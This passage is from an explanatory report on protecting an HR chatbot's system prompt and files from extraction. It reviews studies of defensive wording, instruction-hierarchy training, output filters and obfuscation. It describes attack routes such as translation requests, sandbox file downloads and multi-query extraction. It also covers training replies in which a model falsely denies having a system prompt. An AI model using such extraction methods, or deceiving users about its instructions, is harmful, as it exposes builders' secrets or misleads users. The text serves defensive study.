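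The leave-database password is easy to protect. The software that connects the adviser to the database can hold the password and return only the number of days, so the model never receives it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* shows that other builders make Larkfield's mistake. It tested 1,200 applications on six platforms and judged that 1,064 of them (89 per cent) leaked their prompts. About 1.6 per cent of the leaking applications exposed access secrets, and another 4.7 per cent exposed text from private documents. One popular travel planner had the key to a paid map service in its prompt.

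### Adding a line against disclosure

Builders often add a sentence that forbids the model from revealing its instructions or files. Shen and colleagues tested three such sentences from GPTs that had refused to hand over files. They used each sentence alone and with three different system prompts, uploaded four generated documents to each GPT, and tried to download them through the code sandbox. The table shows the share of files they obtained.

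| Defensive wording | Alone | With prompt 1 | With prompt 2 | With prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Wording A protected every file when it was the GPT's only instruction, but none when the GPT also had a system prompt. Wording B worked only with prompt 1. Wording C, which explicitly forbade downloading and copying files, failed to protect one of 16 files.

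The test covered 12 GPTs and 48 files, and each percentage comes from a single GPT. Even if the four files in a GPT counted as independent trials, four failed downloads would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to 53 per cent. The results are too few to show that explicit wording like C is generally better, but they give Larkfield reason to test any sentence that worked for another builder before relying on it.

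In the survey of 1,200 applications, about 52 per cent of those that leaked, or roughly 553, had a defensive instruction. Even if all 136 applications that didn't leak had one too, the leak rate among applications with such an instruction would be about 80 per cent (553 of 689).

Some laboratory results are more favourable. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found defensive instructions effective, and *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that they greatly weakened every attack tested. However, the first study used only handwritten requests, and the second used attacks that were not designed to get around a defence, whereas an employee who is refused can try a different approach.

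Zheng and colleagues gave the model a more detailed instruction describing the known extraction techniques, which reduced extraction by 18.4 per cent. They call this the practical upper bound for wording-only defences, but testing a few wordings can't establish one. *PSM* (2025) uses software to search for better protective wording while limiting how much usefulness the assistant loses. But Fairoze and colleagues found that firmer wording often made secret numbers easier to infer.

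### Why the model loses sight of the line

When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, which determines how much that token affects the next one. The researchers behind the survey compared the average attention on the defensive instruction with the average attention on the attacker's request:

defence ratio = attention on instruction / (attention on instruction + attention on request)

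In three small open models, this ratio tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, starting with the first token of the reply. The request usually gets a slightly higher raw score because it is closer in meaning to what the model is about to write. The model converts raw scores into attention with an exponential function, which magnifies small differences. For example, a token whose score is higher by 2 receives about 7.4 times the weight.

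A low ratio could be a symptom of a successful attack rather than its cause. The researchers developed AREA to act on the ratio directly. It places a short series of trained numbers right after the defensive instruction to draw the model's attention back to that instruction. They report that AREA protected prompts about as well as the strongest existing defences and left the assistants over 33 per cent more useful on average. This supports their explanation, but AREA requires access to the model's internals, so Larkfield can't add it to an OpenAI model.

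### Training models to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used two kinds of training example to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions. In some, the instructions were compatible, such as a system prompt that asks for a poem and a user who asks for it in Spanish, and the model learned to follow both. In the others, a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking one, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

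To prevent prompt extraction, researchers trained a model to refuse explicit requests for its system prompt or a secret in it. They also trained it to answer ordinary questions about its set-up, such as whether it could browse the web, so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

Training on these examples improved defence against prompt extraction by 63 per cent compared with similar training without them. The model also got better at protecting passwords, although the training contained no attempts to extract them. Explaining the ranking in a system prompt worked much less well than training, but the trained model refused more harmless questions about its system prompt.

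Wallace and colleagues counted a prompt as extracted if the reply contained more than half of its words, and *IHEval* (2025), a later benchmark, uses the same threshold. A complete French translation of an English prompt would contain few of those words, so it would count as a successful defence. The 63 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of protection against translation requests, which worked on many models in Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' audit.

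*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a successor by OpenAI researchers, trained GPT-5 Mini on simple rules that a program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. For each rule, an attacking model wrote a message to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, then revised it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. GPT-5 Mini then answered the final message several times, and the training reinforced the replies that obeyed the rule.

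A model could protect every PIN by refusing whenever a PIN came up. To prevent this, the researchers included requests that looked forbidden but weren't, such as asking for a password that the prompt described as not confidential. Without these requests, the model's helpfulness in safety-related conversations was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

They then paid 127 people to attack the model, with a bonus for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7 per cent against the trained version, although they made more attempts on the trained version (52 per task instead of 33). These figures cover 19 kinds of rule, including bans on emoji, so they are not disclosure rates. Two other tests, which put the rules in the builder's part of the prompt, are closer to Larkfield's situation. On TensorTrust, a set of attacks on assistants that guard a password,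 the original model withstood 76 per cent of attacks and the trained version 91 per cent. In a test of tutors that had to keep an answer from a student, the share rose from 97 to 99 per cent.

The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its replies beat those of the older o1 model 66 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

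Most of OpenAI's newest models kept the code secret in the audit, and this kind of training may be one reason. But it doesn't make a model permanently secure. When Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate kept rising. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and strengthens the training signal as the distance between two conflicting levels grows.

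### Checking the reply

A filter can check a reply after the model has written it. Anthropic recommends that builders try this kind of monitoring before adding leak-resistant wording to the prompt, because complicated precautions there can make the model worse at its main task. It suggests searching replies for keywords or having a second model look for subtler leaks, and warns that no method is foolproof.

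A filter that looks for verbatim copies of the prompt misses translations and paraphrases. Comparing meaning instead should help, but how much depends on how well the software measures meaning. Jiang and colleagues tested a filter whose software was trained mainly on English text, and it could treat a French version of an English prompt as unrelated and let the translation through.

Their own system, PromptKeeper, measures how predictable the reply is to a model that has the prompt:

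M = average of log Pr(next token | prompt, request, reply so far)

Suppose that replies that copy or translate the prompt have an average log-probability of −0.2 per token, or a typical probability of 82 per cent, while ordinary replies average −0.9, or 41 per cent. A reply that averages −0.3 then looks much more like a leak. A French translation can also score high, because a model with the English prompt can predict the next French word.

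PromptKeeper estimates the usual range of M for each kind of reply in advance, then checks which range a new reply fits better. By default, it is tuned to miss 5 per cent of leaks. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 79 real GPT prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives word overlap with the real prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the overlap when output2prompt is run on answers to ordinary questions.

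| Protection | Extraction requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.6 |
| Defensive instruction | 55.6 | 31.5 |
| A model that rewrites suspicious requests | 48.8 | 31.9 |
| Filter that compares meaning | 25.7 | 31.2 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 |
| No system prompt at all | 12.6 | 22.0 |

The last row shows coincidental overlap, since the model had no prompt to leak. With PromptKeeper, overlap was close to that level in both tests, while the defensive instruction made almost no difference.

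Blocking a flagged reply can also give away the secret. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an assistant whose prompt limited emails to 100 words. They had the model repeat sentences that stated various limits between 20 and 200. A version of PromptKeeper that blocked leaks returned nothing when the stated limit was close to 100. The standard PromptKeeper instead generates a new reply under a harmless dummy prompt of similar length, so the model repeats the sentence whether or not the stated limit is correct.

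PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token in the reply, which OpenAI doesn't supply to outside developers. It is also poorly suited to protecting documents, because retrieval adds different passages for each question and PromptKeeper would have to make new estimates each time.

Other filters check requests. A detector for attempts to hijack a model recognised only 38.3 per cent of the extraction requests in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which checks each message and then looks for connections between a user's queries. That could help Larkfield against someone who spreads an extraction over many harmless-looking questions.

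### Replacing the prompt's words

ProxyPrompt, which Zhuang and colleagues published in 2025, removes the readable text that an attacker wants. According to Zheng and colleagues, it replaces the prompt inside the model with a set of numbers, which software adjusts over 50 rounds of training with typical user questions. Someone who asks for the instructions should then get little of the original wording, because the model no longer has it in its input.

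*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) takes a similar approach. In one example, a request made the model repeat its ordinary prompt in full. When the prompt was obfuscated, the same request produced only a short piece of role-play without the critical instructions. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so OpenAI would have to offer them as a service before Larkfield could use them. Neither method stops a competitor from working out the adviser's rules from its answers.

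### What the stronger protections cost

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* compared seven defences on 50 system prompts. The defences included PromptKeeper, prompt obfuscation and SysVec, which, like ProxyPrompt, replaces the prompt with learned numbers. The paper did not test ProxyPrompt. A model judge scored leakage (lower is better) and usefulness (higher is better) from 1 to 10.

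| Protection | Llama 2 7B: leakage | Usefulness | Llama 3.1 8B: leakage | Usefulness | Mistral 7B: leakage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four wording defences | 5.4–6.1 | 7.1–7.6 | 5.6–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 | 5.3–6.4 | 6.0–7.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 5.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SysVec | 1.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

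The two methods that replace the prompt nearly eliminated leakage, but they made the assistants much less useful. Both methods learn what a prompt does from a limited set of examples, so behaviour that the examples don't cover can disappear. If no example mentioned sick leave, the adviser might lose Larkfield's rule about it.

PromptKeeper became less useful because of false alarms. Ordinary replies to open-ended questions vary widely in predictability, so many look like leaks. After each false alarm, the employee gets an answer written under the dummy prompt, without Larkfield's instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, PromptKeeper also leaked more than the best wording defence, although it had worked well on that model in its developers' tests. The two studies used different attacks and prompts, so its protection may not carry over to other applications.

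These results only partly support Anthropic's advice. The wording defences kept usefulness far higher than the filter did, but the table doesn't include an undefended assistant, so it doesn't show how much these defences reduced usefulness. However, Anthropic recommends light monitoring, and a program that alerts the personnel department without changing the reply can't make the adviser less useful.

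Safeguards may help more on a model that is still easy to fool. When Guo and colleagues at OpenAI added safeguards to the original GPT-5 Mini, some improved its resistance with only a slight loss of capability. On the trained version, the same safeguards barely improved resistance to a fixed set of attacks, or even reduced it. But having the model check its own replies cut human attackers' success rate from 11.7 to 7.1 per cent, so a safeguard that seems useless against fixed attacks can still help against people who adapt.

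### Access control on the platform

None of these protections would have blocked the routes that bypassed the model on OpenAI's platform. Apart from interface changes that only OpenAI can make, Shen and colleagues recommend that builders turn off the code tool. In their tests, this prevented downloads far more reliably than any sentence in the prompt.

They also suggest that builders give files random names, which reveal nothing about the files, and upload about 100,000 tokens of meaningless text. This filler should push the real documents out of the retrieval messages, which included the smallest files first. But a GPT could have at most 20 files. If Larkfield used two for its real documents, the other 18 would need to average about 5,600 tokens each, and a real document shorter than the filler files would still be included first. Larkfield would also have to check that the adviser could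 still find its answers.

A platform can also limit how much any one person receives. Suppose that Larkfield's files are split into 1,000 passages and each question retrieves four. An employee limited to 50 questions a month can receive at most 200 passages a month, however she words her requests. Several employees could pool their results, and one employee could collect all the passages over at least five months, but the limit works even when the model doesn't recognise an attack.

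### Declining to answer and denying the prompt

An assistant can protect its prompt by saying that it can't share its instructions or by claiming not to have any. The training examples in Wallace and colleagues include both. In one, the model says that it can't help with a request for its instructions. In another, a user asks about the first message in the chat, and the model claims that it was the user's own. This is false because the system prompt came first. The researchers generated such replies deliberately, by telling models to act as if they could not see the system message.

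Anthropic gives builders a sample prompt that falls between the two. The prompt contains a company's private formula for operating profit and tells the model not to mention the formula. If anyone asks about its instructions, the model is supposed to say that it uses "standard financial analysis techniques". The model doesn't deny having instructions, but a user would wrongly conclude that the calculation was standard.

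The sample also fails to keep the formula secret. The user supplies revenue of 100 million dollars, direct costs of 40 million, overheads of 30 million and 5 million in staff share payments. Subtracting direct costs and overheads from revenue gives 30 million, but the model answers 35 million. Anyone who notices that the difference equals the share payments can guess that the formula leaves them out.

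PromptKeeper can mislead users in another way. If an employee asks for the adviser's instructions and the filter detects a leak, a model that has only the dummy prompt writes the new reply. That model could present the dummy instructions as the real ones, and the employee would have no reason to doubt them.

Larkfield would gain little by having the adviser deny that it has instructions, since employees can assume that a company's assistant has them. If the adviser instead gives the same reply to every question about its instructions, saying that they exist and that it can't share them, it tells the truth without revealing any particular rule. An employee in debt also learns that the adviser may be leaving something out, so she knows to ask the personnel department.

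### Treating the prompt as public

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito concluded in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that "prompts are not secrets", and OWASP takes a similar position. A builder who accepts this can write every prompt assuming that users will read it. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 companies and found that most of the text was operational detail. Publishing such text would often do the builder little harm.

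Builders can't count on platforms to fix the leaks either. When the researchers who surveyed 1,200 applications reported their findings, all six platforms acknowledged them, but only Alibaba and Baidu formally rated the problem's severity, both as medium. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate faults that it can fix directly.

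The argument is weaker for a builder whose instructions are most of the product. That builder may reasonably accept a somewhat less useful assistant if it makes the prompt harder to copy.

The argument doesn't extend to the consultancy's comparison or an employee's medical record, because Larkfield has no right to publish them. Larkfield can't guarantee that the adviser will keep them private, so it should give the adviser only what the person asking may see. For personal records, this means checking the employee's login before fetching her own file. For the comparison, Larkfield could buy a licence that lets all its staff read it. If the consultancy won't sell one, Larkfield could replace the comparison with a short list of facts that the consultancy has agreed to let employees see.
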